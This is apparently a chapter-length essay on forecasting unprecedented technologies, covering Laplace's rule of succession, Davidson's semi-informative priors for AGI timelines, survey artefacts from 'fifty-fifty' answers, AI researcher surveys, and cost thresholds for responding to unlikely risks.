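Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. If we estimate the probability as the share of past days on which it rose, we are certain after only three sunrises, which is too confident. Laplace instead assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *N* sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is four fifths after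 three.

For an invention, let *p* be the unknown chance that researchers succeed in any one year. If *p* is the true chance, they fail *n* years running with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We therefore weight each value of *p* by (1 − *p*)ⁿ and take the average:

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2).

There is also a proof without calculus, which *Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces to a problem Thomas Bayes posed about a billiard table. We roll one ball and mark where it stops. Each later ball that stops to the left of the mark is a success. If *n* later balls have all stopped to the right, the *n* + 1 stopping points divide the table into *n* + 2 gaps, and the mark is the leftmost point. The next ball is equally likely to stop in any gap, since we don't know how wide the gaps are. Only a ball that stops in the leftmost gap is a success,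 so the probability of success is 1/(*n* + 2).

The answer is the same as if we had started with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, generalises the rule by changing these imaginary results. Suppose we start with one success and *k* failures. The chance of success in the first real year is then 1/(*k* + 1). This is the *first-trial probability*, the credence that people will achieve something unprecedented in the first period in which they try. If we call it *f*, then *k* = 1/*f* − 1.

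After *n* real failures, the chance of failing again next year is (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + 1). To find the chance of failing for *m* more years, we multiply the chances for each year. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (*n* + *k*)/(*n* + *k* + *m*). The chance of success within *m* years is 1 minus this, or

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1).

### The next fifty years, seen from 2006

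Researchers usually date the field of artificial intelligence from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Someone looking fifty years ahead in 2006 had fifty failed years behind them, so *n* and *m* were both 50. For four values of *f*, the table gives the chance of a human-level machine by 2056, and the chance of one by 2006 that someone with the same *f* would have given in 1956.

| First-trial probability | In 1956, chance within fifty years | In 2006, chance within fifty more |
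|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 98% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 34% | 25% |
| 1/300 | 14% | 12.5% |
| 1/1,000 | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Laplace's rule gives an almost even chance in 2006, but only because its starting assumption is extremely optimistic. Someone who applied it in 1956 would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 98% chance of success by 2006. Fifty years of failure then lowered the 98% to about 50%.

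The 50% also contains no information about computers. Whenever we look as far ahead as we look back, Laplace's rule gives *n*/(2*n* + 1), which is close to one half for any project that has failed for more than a few years. Looking 25 years ahead from 2006 would give 33%, and looking 100 years ahead would give 66%. With these dates, the formula approaches 50/100 as *f* rises towards 1, so one half is the highest answer it can give, not a midpoint between optimism and pessimism.

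The record of failure matters much less when the first-trial probability is low. If that probability is 1/300, we start with 299 imaginary failures, and fifty real ones lower the chance of success in the next half-century only from 14% to 12.5%. Fifty years of failed research are therefore strong evidence against an expectation of quick success, but they give a sceptic only a weak argument that machine intelligence must be far off.

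All these figures assume that the machine will arrive eventually. Suppose that in 1956 we had given a 20% chance that it was impossible. With *f* at 1/2, fifty years of failure would raise that to 93%, because failure is certain if the machine is impossible and very unlikely otherwise. The chance of a machine by 2056 would then be 3.6%. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of impossibility would rise only to 23%, and the chance of a machine by 2056 would be 9.7%, so the more optimistic starting point gives the lower forecast once we allow for impossibility.

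### What a uniform starting point assumes

Laplace's assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely favours short waits, although it looks neutral. It gives a 50% probability to *p* being above one half, in which case researchers would take less than two years on average, and only 1% to *p* being below 1/100, in which case they would take more than a century on average. This is the problem of the cube factory again, because an even spread over the yearly chance of success is very uneven over the waiting time. Mayo (2021), in *Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, says that statisticians gave up the search for truly uninformative starting points about twenty years earlier for this kind of reason.

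*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform spread makes a value of *p* between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes rarely succeed, so the first range deserves more credence. Davidson gives examples in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after a second country had nuclear weapons, and a 50% chance in 2003 that the Gherkin, a new London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. People had good reasons to reject both figures before each year began.

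The rule's answer also depends on how long each trial lasts. The chance of success within ten years of starting is 83% if each trial lasts two years, 91% if it lasts one year and 99% if it lasts a month. This problem disappears if we choose *f* to match a claim about a fixed period. If we think researchers have a 10% chance of succeeding in their first twenty years, *f* is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give about 18% for the fifty years after 2006. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* offers another way to deal with the choice of unit.

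### How Davidson chose the first-trial probability

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and whether it had produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

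To choose *f*, Davidson used *reference classes*, which are groups of cases that resemble the one in question. He found the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Taken alone, that median suggests an *f* of 1/76, because the formula gives an even chance of success within 1/*f* − 1 years. But a list of successes omits the fields that failed, so his conservative estimate was 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first century.

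Davidson's best data came from the research group AI Impacts, which had found that an unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem, and called conjectures the least informative class. He also considered technologies that transform work and society, and counted two in history. He used the last class to check the method. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and a value of *f* that made several of them likely to arrive within a decade would be too high.

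Applying the formula to his values gives these results for the question asked in 2006.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of a machine by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 at the lowest; 1/300 (conservative); 1/50 (optimistic) | 1.6%; 12.5%; 34% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 22% |
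| High-impact technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 25%, or below 12.5% |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 19% |

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. After 64 years of failure, 1/300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

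Two other choices matter less than *f*. One is how many imaginary successes to start with, which controls how fast we learn from failure. If *f* is 1/100, fifty failures lower the chance for the next year to 1/150 with one imaginary success, 1/600 with a tenth of a success, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop was too large with a tenth and too small with ten, and preferred a number between a half and one.

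The other choice is when to start counting. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts as a failure, the estimate falls from 4% to about 0.2%. Davidson argued that ancient years should count for less because technology changed so slowly then. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

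### Counting researchers and computing power

Treating each calendar year as one trial is crude, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also treated each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by 4.3%. A year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

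The 64 failed years then count as about 159, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as about 40. With *f* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%, twice the figure for calendar years. The same adjustment raises the 2006 estimate for the next fifty years from 12.5% to about 23%.

Computing power had grown even faster. Its price had fallen by a factor of about a hundred billion since 1956, and developers were spending more on each large system. Training the language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. When Davidson treated each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest system as a trial, his central estimate rose to 15%. That estimate depended on a forecast of spending on the largest system, which he thought might reach anywhere from $100 million to $100 billion by 2036.

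He combined the methods in a weighted average and adjusted the weights for the failures up to 2020. If those failures were twice as likely under one method as under another, the first method's weight doubled relative to the second's. He also assigned an initial probability of 10% to AGI being impossible. His final estimate of the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

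### Reviewers' objections and later evidence

In his reply to the reviewers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson discusses the objection that research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. On this view, research builds on earlier work, so nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson answered by dividing the problem into independent parts while keeping the chance of success in the first century fixed. This lowers the chance in the early decades and raises it later. The estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and to 6.9% with a hundred.

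These increases depend on not knowing how many parts remain unsolved. If we had known in 2020 that three independent parts remained, even Laplace's generous rule would have given each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and all three together only 0.8%. The isolated person could not know how many parts remained, but someone who followed the research might have had an opinion about it.

Another reviewer preferred a weighted set of probabilities to a single one. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), which discusses a draft, begins by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, went further, saying that it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut first trial, let alone give it a probability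 that affects all the later ones, and calling the result "useless". That is too harsh, because although the first trial is artificial, a claim about the first fifty or hundred years of research is not, and either claim can be used to set *f*.

The more serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately ignored everything AI systems could do, although he warned that for some people this was the most important evidence. The only result his method records is whether AGI exists yet. He calculated that if it did not exist by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

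But AI advanced considerably during those years. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander wrote in 2023 that AI had moved faster than most people expected since 2017, and that the language model GPT-4 "sort of qualifies as an AGI". AI systems can now do much more of the intellectual work in Davidson's definition than they could then. Davidson's method would have lowered the estimate over this period, even though the evidence he excluded gave strong reasons to raise it. A forecaster in 2026 should not use the 8% as a starting point.

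### Two base rates for one machine

The choice of reference class can change an answer completely. Alexander's example is whether AI more intelligent than humans would kill everyone. Somebody could count about a hundred major inventions since people began farming, point out that humanity survived them all, and put the base rate (the share of past cases that ended in extinction) at about 0%. Alexander replies that about a dozen times one intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which makes the base rate about 100%.

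With no disasters in a hundred inventions, Laplace's rule gives a 1/102 chance of disaster next time, or about 1%. With twelve replacements in twelve cases, it gives a 13/14 chance of another, or about 93%. A superhuman machine would be both an invention and a more intelligent successor, and the rule gives no way to decide which description matters more.

One can challenge the second class because *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus* and could not have tested it first. Someone could equally object that no earlier invention could make its own plans. Both objections are arguments about how AI would work, which the base rates were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander says people on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play. He concludes that choosing between base rates takes as much argument as any other approach to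 the question.

Arrival dates raise the same difficulty. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. For the time to realisation, their examples were computers, which took about a century from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight, which took more than two thousand years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Seen from 2006, the chance of a machine by 2056 is 25% if we treat a hundred years as the median and 2.4% if we use two thousand.

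### Whether indifference returns

The work left Davidson suspicious of starting points that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, and he recommended basing them on reference classes wherever possible. His *f* would change if scientific fields had a worse record, so it does not come from the principle of indifference. But when he combines the methods, his central estimate gives the same initial weight, 30%, to calendar years, researchers' work and computing power. He says he set the weights by intuition. Someone who divided the methods differently could get a different average, just as Keynes could change a probability by regrouping countries.

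The choice still has much less influence here than in the section on indifference, where spreading credence evenly over different quantities gave anything from 5% to 98% for arrival within fifty years. With Davidson's preferred range for *f*, the 2006 calculation in calendar years gives 4.5% to 25%. That range is wide, but people can argue about it by looking for more cases, such as fields that never reached their goals.

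A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online introduction to Davidson's work, points out that the same starting point should also apply to other technologies in the same reference classes. The examples include mind reading and medical progress fast enough to outpace ageing, which resemble the technologies that Nordmann thought ethicists took too seriously. If ten such projects were independent and each had a 12.5% chance of succeeding within fifty years, the chance of at least one success would be about 74%. For the philosopher's stone, however, Davidson would use a lower *f*, start counting earlier and assign a higher probability to its being impossible, because no serious scientific field is looking for it.

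Somebody assessing Bostrom's claim in 2006 could therefore reach 12.5%, or 23% after counting the growth in research effort, without knowing how anyone would write the software. Many people would call either figure a "substantial probability", though neither is close to one half. A sceptic who accepted the calculation in calendar years but wanted an answer of 1% would need an *f* of about 1/4,900, which means even odds in 1956 that the work would take about 4,900 years or more. Otherwise the sceptic would have to be very confident that the machine was impossible, or offer evidence about the research itself.

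## What people mean when they answer "fifty-fifty"

Nobody using Davidson's preferred first-trial probabilities in 2006 would have arrived at a probability of one half for the next fifty years. Yet people who answer surveys about uncertain events choose 50% remarkably often. Some think the event is as likely as not. Others say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea, but the researcher still records a probability of 0.5. Some respondents therefore seem to move from a lack of certainty to equal probability, at least in their recorded answers, whether or not Bostrom did.

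### Too many fifties

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking. The answers had a peak at 50, which seemed far too high for such events. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the peak to the open-ended format, in which respondents supply their own number between 0 and 100. In two studies, the peak disappeared when people used a scale with explicit options. Interviews in which people thought aloud while answering supported this explanation, because people often said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a number.

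In *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2000) studied what makes the peak at fifty larger, using a big sample of adolescents and adults. Fifties were more common among children, less educated adults and people who were weaker with numbers, and when people felt they had little control over the event. They were less common when the question was about the percentage of a population that would suffer some harm than when it was about one person's risk. A question about machine intelligence by 2050 concerns a single event that hardly any respondent can control, so it is the kind of question that tends to draw fifties, but AI researchers are much better with numbers than most people, which should make them less likely to give that answer.

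Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, and then asked them to explain their answers. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that no one can know the chances. Respondents who gave these explanations also gave probabilities that matched their health less closely.

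### A line instead of an empty box

The largest experiment on answer format is Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*. They asked 5,366 Dutch adults eighteen questions, mostly about health, such as the chance of catching flu or of dying within ten years. They randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a similar line that magnified the area around the click. Answers of 50% made up 13% of the typed answers, but only 3% of those on the plain line and 1% of those on the magnified one.

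Most of that drop comes from the way the computer recorded the clicks. It stored them to two decimal places on both lines, so a click at 50.21% did not count as a fifty. After rounding to whole numbers, the share of fifties was 9% on the plain line and 8% on the magnified one. The change of format therefore removed about a third of the fifties.

The answers stayed about as good without those fifties, and some improved, whereas removing careful estimates should have made them worse. For example, people who think they are likely to catch flu without a vaccination have more reason to get one, so this belief should correlate with vaccination. Its correlation with having had a flu shot in the past year was 0.28 for typed answers and 0.41 for the plain line, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

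However, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, compared the two formats and found signs that people who would have typed 50 as a figure of speech put their mark almost anywhere on a line, as we would expect if they had no number in mind for the line to reveal. Marks scattered evenly from 0 to 100 also average 50, which may be why the averages in the Dutch experiment changed so little. The average reported chance of dying within ten years was 24.0% for typed answers and 24.6% for the plain line. A survey without a peak at 50 may therefore contain just as many answers from people who had no number in mind.

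### Fifties that people meant

Interviewers can also ask people what they meant. In 2008 the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans, asked for the chance that shares in a mutual fund would gain value over the next year. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) reports that 3,399 of the 15,727 respondents answered 50%. Interviewers then asked this group whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure about the chances, and 2,124 (62%) said they were unsure. Up to 1,275 therefore did mean that the two were equally likely, and an analyst who deleted every 50% answer would discard their estimates too.

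Gouret reached a similar figure without relying on what people say about their own answers. An earlier American survey had asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a fund and to name the lowest and highest amounts it might be worth a year later. It then asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than various sums. If someone names $600 as the lowest amount and the first sum is $500, the chance of exceeding that sum should be close to 100%, so a person who answers 50% cannot have had a definite set of probabilities in mind. By this test, at least 55% to 70% of the fifties carried no information, depending on the survey wave.

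Only 60% to 65% of the responses that the test identified as uninformative were fifties. Most of the rest were other multiples of five or ten, so someone who says 70% may know as little as someone who says 50%.

### Equal shares for the cases in the question

People who do try to work out a number often start by dividing the probability equally among the possible cases, and the wording of the question can affect how many cases they consider. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day of that week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Equal division gives Sunday a probability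 of 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second, and people's answers leaned towards the figure that fitted the wording they saw. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explain that people begin with equal probabilities for the cases in front of them and then adjust too little for what they know.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether a wording that brings seven days to mind simply makes people more cautious by asking about the chance that the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Counting days now gives 5/7, or 71%, which is more than one half. The 22 people whose question suggested two cases gave an average of 61%, and the 20 whose question suggested seven gave 72%, so the wording that suggested more cases raised the answer.

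These were small groups, but Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the experiment with 603 Americans and got averages of 57% and 67%. They also repeated a question about a job applicant, K.T., which gave people some information about her. A company would hire ten of its 100 applicants, and a letter described K.T. as bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. The median estimate of her chance of being hired was 70% when the question's wording suggested two cases and 50% when it suggested a hundred applicants competing for ten places.

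Other results did not replicate. In the original study, 23% of people preferred a gamble on one company's shares to a certain $10 when the wording suggested two cases, against 11% when it suggested thirty companies. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that could be chance. People's stated probabilities for the same shares did not differ reliably in the replication either, and its gamble was imaginary, so these results do not show that wording changes what people say without changing what they do. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, classes it as mixed.

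Letting people give a range does not solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the lower and upper probabilities people state also depend on the number of cases. A forecaster who replaces 50% with "between 30% and 70%" may still have started from the same two cases.

### When AI researchers expect human-level machines

Polls about machine intelligence go back at least to 1972. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of the people Michie polled at a London lecture series that year thought something like human-level intelligence would take fifty years or more. Much larger surveys followed. In the autumn of 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI has since reached milestones that they expected to take two decades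 or more, so their answers show what they thought in 2023 and are not a current forecast. The answers are still useful for studying how the question affects the answer.

Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. Both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted the machines. The table gives the year in which each combined forecast reached 50%, including forecasts from two earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a wait of 122 years, which gives the table's date of 2138.

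| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than humans should also be able to do every occupation better, or nearly every one. Yet the forecast dates for the two are about seventy years apart or more in every survey. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance for occupations by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the chance rose steadily between those dates, it was about 15% in 2047, when the forecast for tasks reached 50%. Unless respondents saw a large difference between the two achievements, at least one of these figures depends heavily on how the question was asked.

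Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about particular hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may have counted physical work for occupations but not for tasks, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

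The researchers also asked their questions in two ways. They gave half the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability at each. For high-level machine intelligence, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years when people supplied years and after 34 years when they supplied probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, also used both forms. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

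### What stray fifties would do to a forecast

Grace and colleagues arrived at the date 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The date does not mean that most researchers wrote "50%". Only people who were given fixed periods could have answered "fifty-fifty", because the others were given fixed probabilities and asked for years.

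Even among them, stray answers of 50% would not necessarily have moved the date much. Suppose that most respondents put the chance of arrival at 30% within 20 years and 65% within 50, and that one in five writes 50% for both because they have no idea. The averages become 34% and 62%. On a straight line between the two periods, the forecast reaches 50% after about 37 years with or without the stray answers. These answers pull the average toward 50% in both periods but don't change when it reaches 50%, so they are a poor explanation of the gap between 17 and 34 years.

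Fifty-fifty answers matter much more when the other probabilities are low. If four in five respondents put the chance of arrival within ten years at 5%, and the rest write 50%, the average is 14%. A reader might think a 14% chance worth preparing for, although 10 of those 14 percentage points come from people who meant that they did not know. The median would still be 5%, so anyone who quotes an average survey probability as evidence that a technology cannot be dismissed should look at the median as well.

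Survey respondents who had to divide 100% among several outcomes of high-level machine intelligence gave "extremely bad" ones, such as human extinction, an average of 9%. When the question was only whether AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the average was 16%, even though this outcome seems narrower. We would expect a difference in this direction if people start from equal shares, because a question with two cases suggests a larger share for each than a question with several. But the median was 5% both times, well below either average, and in the 2022 survey the averages were only about two points apart, so the comparison is only suggestive. The medians also show that AI researchers do not answer 50% to everything they are unsure about.

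### Checking one person's 50%

None of this evidence can show whether a particular forecaster's 50% is an artefact. In the American survey about shares, 62% of the people who answered 50% said they were unsure. The proportion may be quite different among AI researchers, and knowing it would not tell us which of them were unsure. An answer based on little evidence can also be sincere. A comment on *But isn't it strange that there are so many questions*, a post on LessWrong, points out that we should expect many middling probabilities when the world is hard to understand.

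Asking about several deadlines can help show what someone means by 50%. One half can rarely be right for all of them, so someone who gives machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2035, by 2050 and by 2080 is probably using the number as a phrase rather than as an estimate. In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents asked about fixed periods each gave probabilities for three dates, so an analyst could check each person's answers for this pattern.

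## When an unlikely technology deserves attention

Even a sincere estimate of 50% leaves open whether anybody should do anything about the technology. Bostrom wanted machine intelligence to get "serious attention", and Nordmann objected to taking things seriously merely because nobody can rule them out. A government could take a technology seriously by commissioning a study of it, watching for signs that it is coming, preparing for its arrival, or restricting research on it. These responses differ greatly in cost, so each becomes worthwhile at a different probability.

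### Four responses and their thresholds

Suppose a technology might cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would avert a tenth of it. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves 100*p* units on average. That is more than it costs if *p* is above 1%. In general, a precaution that costs *c* and averts a fraction *a* of a loss *L* is worth taking when

*p* > *c*/(*aL*).

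A study is worth funding only if its findings might change what the government does. Suppose the government thinks there is a one-in-four chance that experts would put the probability of the loss at 2%, and a three-in-four chance that they would rule it out. The government's own probability for the loss is then 0.5%, too low to justify the precaution. But if the experts said 2%, the government would take the precaution, avoiding an expected loss of 2 units at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 1. A one-in-four chance of that gain is worth 0.25 units, so a study that costs 0.05 is worth funding. It would be worth funding as long as the chance of a 2% finding was above 5%, which corresponds to a probability of loss above 0.1%.

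Monitoring lets the government delay the precaution until it has a warning. Suppose monitoring costs 0.1 units, never gives a false alarm, and gives a warning in time in half the cases where the loss would otherwise occur. After a warning, the government spends 1 unit to avert a loss of 100. Monitoring therefore saves 49.5*p* units on average, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above about 0.2%.

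Restricting research usually means giving up much more, because the same research has other uses. If restrictions would prevent half the loss but eliminate 50 units of benefits, they are worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%.

| Response | Cost | Worthwhile, compared with doing nothing, if the probability of the loss is above |
|---|---|---|
| Study the technology | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Monitor progress | 0.1 | 0.2% |
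| Prepare now | 1 | 1% |
| Restrict research | 50 | 10% |

The costs are invented, and different costs would give different thresholds. The thresholds also change when a government compares the responses with each other. If it can monitor and wait for a warning, preparing immediately is better only when the probability is above about 1.8%.

These calculations use the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability that the technology arrives. Suppose a reader in 2006 accepted the 12.5% chance of a human-level machine by 2056 that follows from Davidson's best guess, and thought that such a machine would have a one-in-ten chance of causing the loss. The probability of the loss would then be 1.25%. At that level, preparing would be better than doing nothing, and monitoring would be better still. A sceptic who put the chance of the machine at 1% would get 0.1%, which is barely enough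 to justify a study. Both readers would have reason to want the question looked into, and neither needs a probability anywhere near one half to reach that conclusion.

### Roache's reply to Nordmann

Nordmann had complained that ethicists were squandering scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation was not the real problem. She thought ethicists and scientists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely to arise. If an event would be bad enough, preparing for it can be the best course even though it will probably never happen.

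In *Speculative Ethics*, King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct her argument as follows. Some speculative possibilities would be very harmful or very beneficial, and people need ethical analysis to find out which, so that they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones. Ethicists should therefore consider future possibilities. Otherwise, they could only react to problems that science had already created.

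Roache does not answer all of Nordmann's critique. In a note, she mentions his charges that speculative ethicists make their scenarios look more probable than they are and that some of their questions are unintelligible. She sets both aside because she does not think they amount to a compelling case against speculation by themselves. But the charge about equal probability matters to her own argument, because anyone who weighs how bad an event would be against how likely it is needs a roughly correct probability. With the costs in the table, a government that mistakes a probability of 0.15% for 15% will restrict research when it should have commissioned a study.

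Roache gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which some people went to court to stop because of an extremely slim chance that it would destroy the Earth. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. If every non-zero chance of catastrophe justified a ban, chemists could never make a new compound, because it might conceivably start a reaction that destroys the ozone layer.

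That is a good argument against bans, but Roache needs only the weaker claim that an unlikely catastrophe can deserve some response. *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, also holds that calling a disaster very unlikely is not enough to dismiss it. Physicists did investigate the risk, at far less cost than abandoning the collider. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson says in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that they were able to resolve the concern mainly by pointing to similar collisions in nature.

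Roache also describes a child trapped in a cave. Most people would send a rescue team even if it was very unlikely to find the child alive. King and colleagues change the case so that children are lost in several caves and there are too few rescuers for all of them. The rescuers should then start where their chances are best. This shows why probability matters when resources are short, but Roache never denied this, and she accepts that some projects are too speculative to be worth the resources.

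Her other example is bacteria that resist every antibiotic. They were not yet a problem, so people who attended only to current problems would ignore them. King and colleagues reply that resistance was already killing patients, and that research on existing resistance would also help against total resistance. But they concede that people would be right to prepare even if there were no present problem. Their position ends up close to Roache's, since they accept that people can legitimately consider speculative possibilities as long as they weigh them against actual and imminent ones.

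### Is ethical concern scarce?

The editors of a collection on nanoethics argued that even remote possibilities merit consideration if they would be disruptive enough, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied in 2009 that the editors had overlooked what else ethicists could do with the time spent on such concerns.

They gave examples of what ethicists had neglected. Many ethicists were discussing how brain implants that read thoughts might affect privacy, although nobody knew enough about the brain to say how such implants would perform. Meanwhile, doctors were using deep-brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease. It helped patients greatly but could also alter their moods and even their personalities, and few nanoethicists had written about this. Remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients dealt with doctors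 and hospitals, had also received little attention.

The threshold calculation can include opportunity costs. Suppose a government has 1 unit to spend and could use it to prevent 5 units of harm that people are already suffering. The precaution would have to prevent more than 5 units of expected harm to be the better choice, so its threshold rises from 1% to 5%. Scarcity therefore gives the government a reason to demand a higher probability, but not to ignore all speculative harms, since a precaution with a large enough expected benefit would still come first.

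It is also unclear how scarce ethical concern is. Nordmann and Rip report that in 2003 critics complained of a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers. They call the speculative part of this work an over-supply, produced in response to demand. But if funding can create so much work in six years, the supply is not fixed, and work on mind-reading machines does not always take time away from work on Parkinson's patients.

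King and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. They cite a complaint that debate about the moral status of embryos had crowded out other questions about stem cells, such as informed consent and the exploitation of women. This suggests that topics compete for attention, although embryo research was a current issue rather than a speculative one. They also describe the Human Genome Project, which spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. In 1999 its leader, Francis Collins, imagined doctors in 2010 prescribing preventive drugs based on a patient's genes. Medicine had not reached that point by 2010, but King and colleagues think the early work was still useful because it helped people draw up guidelines and laws on genetic information. Ethicists can therefore start a decade or more too early without wasting their time, provided that some of the problems they work on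 are real.

### Arguments from mere possibility

Some people argue for a precaution without mentioning any probability. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a *mere possibility argument*, because it draws a practical conclusion solely from the fact that an action can have a certain result. People use the negative version to oppose an action that can have a bad result, and the positive version to support an action that can have a good one. For example, an opponent of nanotechnology can argue that it could lead to a new means of mind control, and a supporter can argue that it could lead to tiny devices that clear blocked arteries.

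Hansson accepts some arguments of this kind. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to believe that it is, but the visitor should still put it down. He loses nothing of value by doing so, so *c* in the formula is close to zero and almost any probability that the pistol is loaded is high enough to justify putting it down.

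Technology is rarely like this. Devices that carry drugs to a particular organ may prove toxic after many years of use, as an opponent could say, but they may also cure diseases better than existing treatments. People could therefore die if the research stopped.

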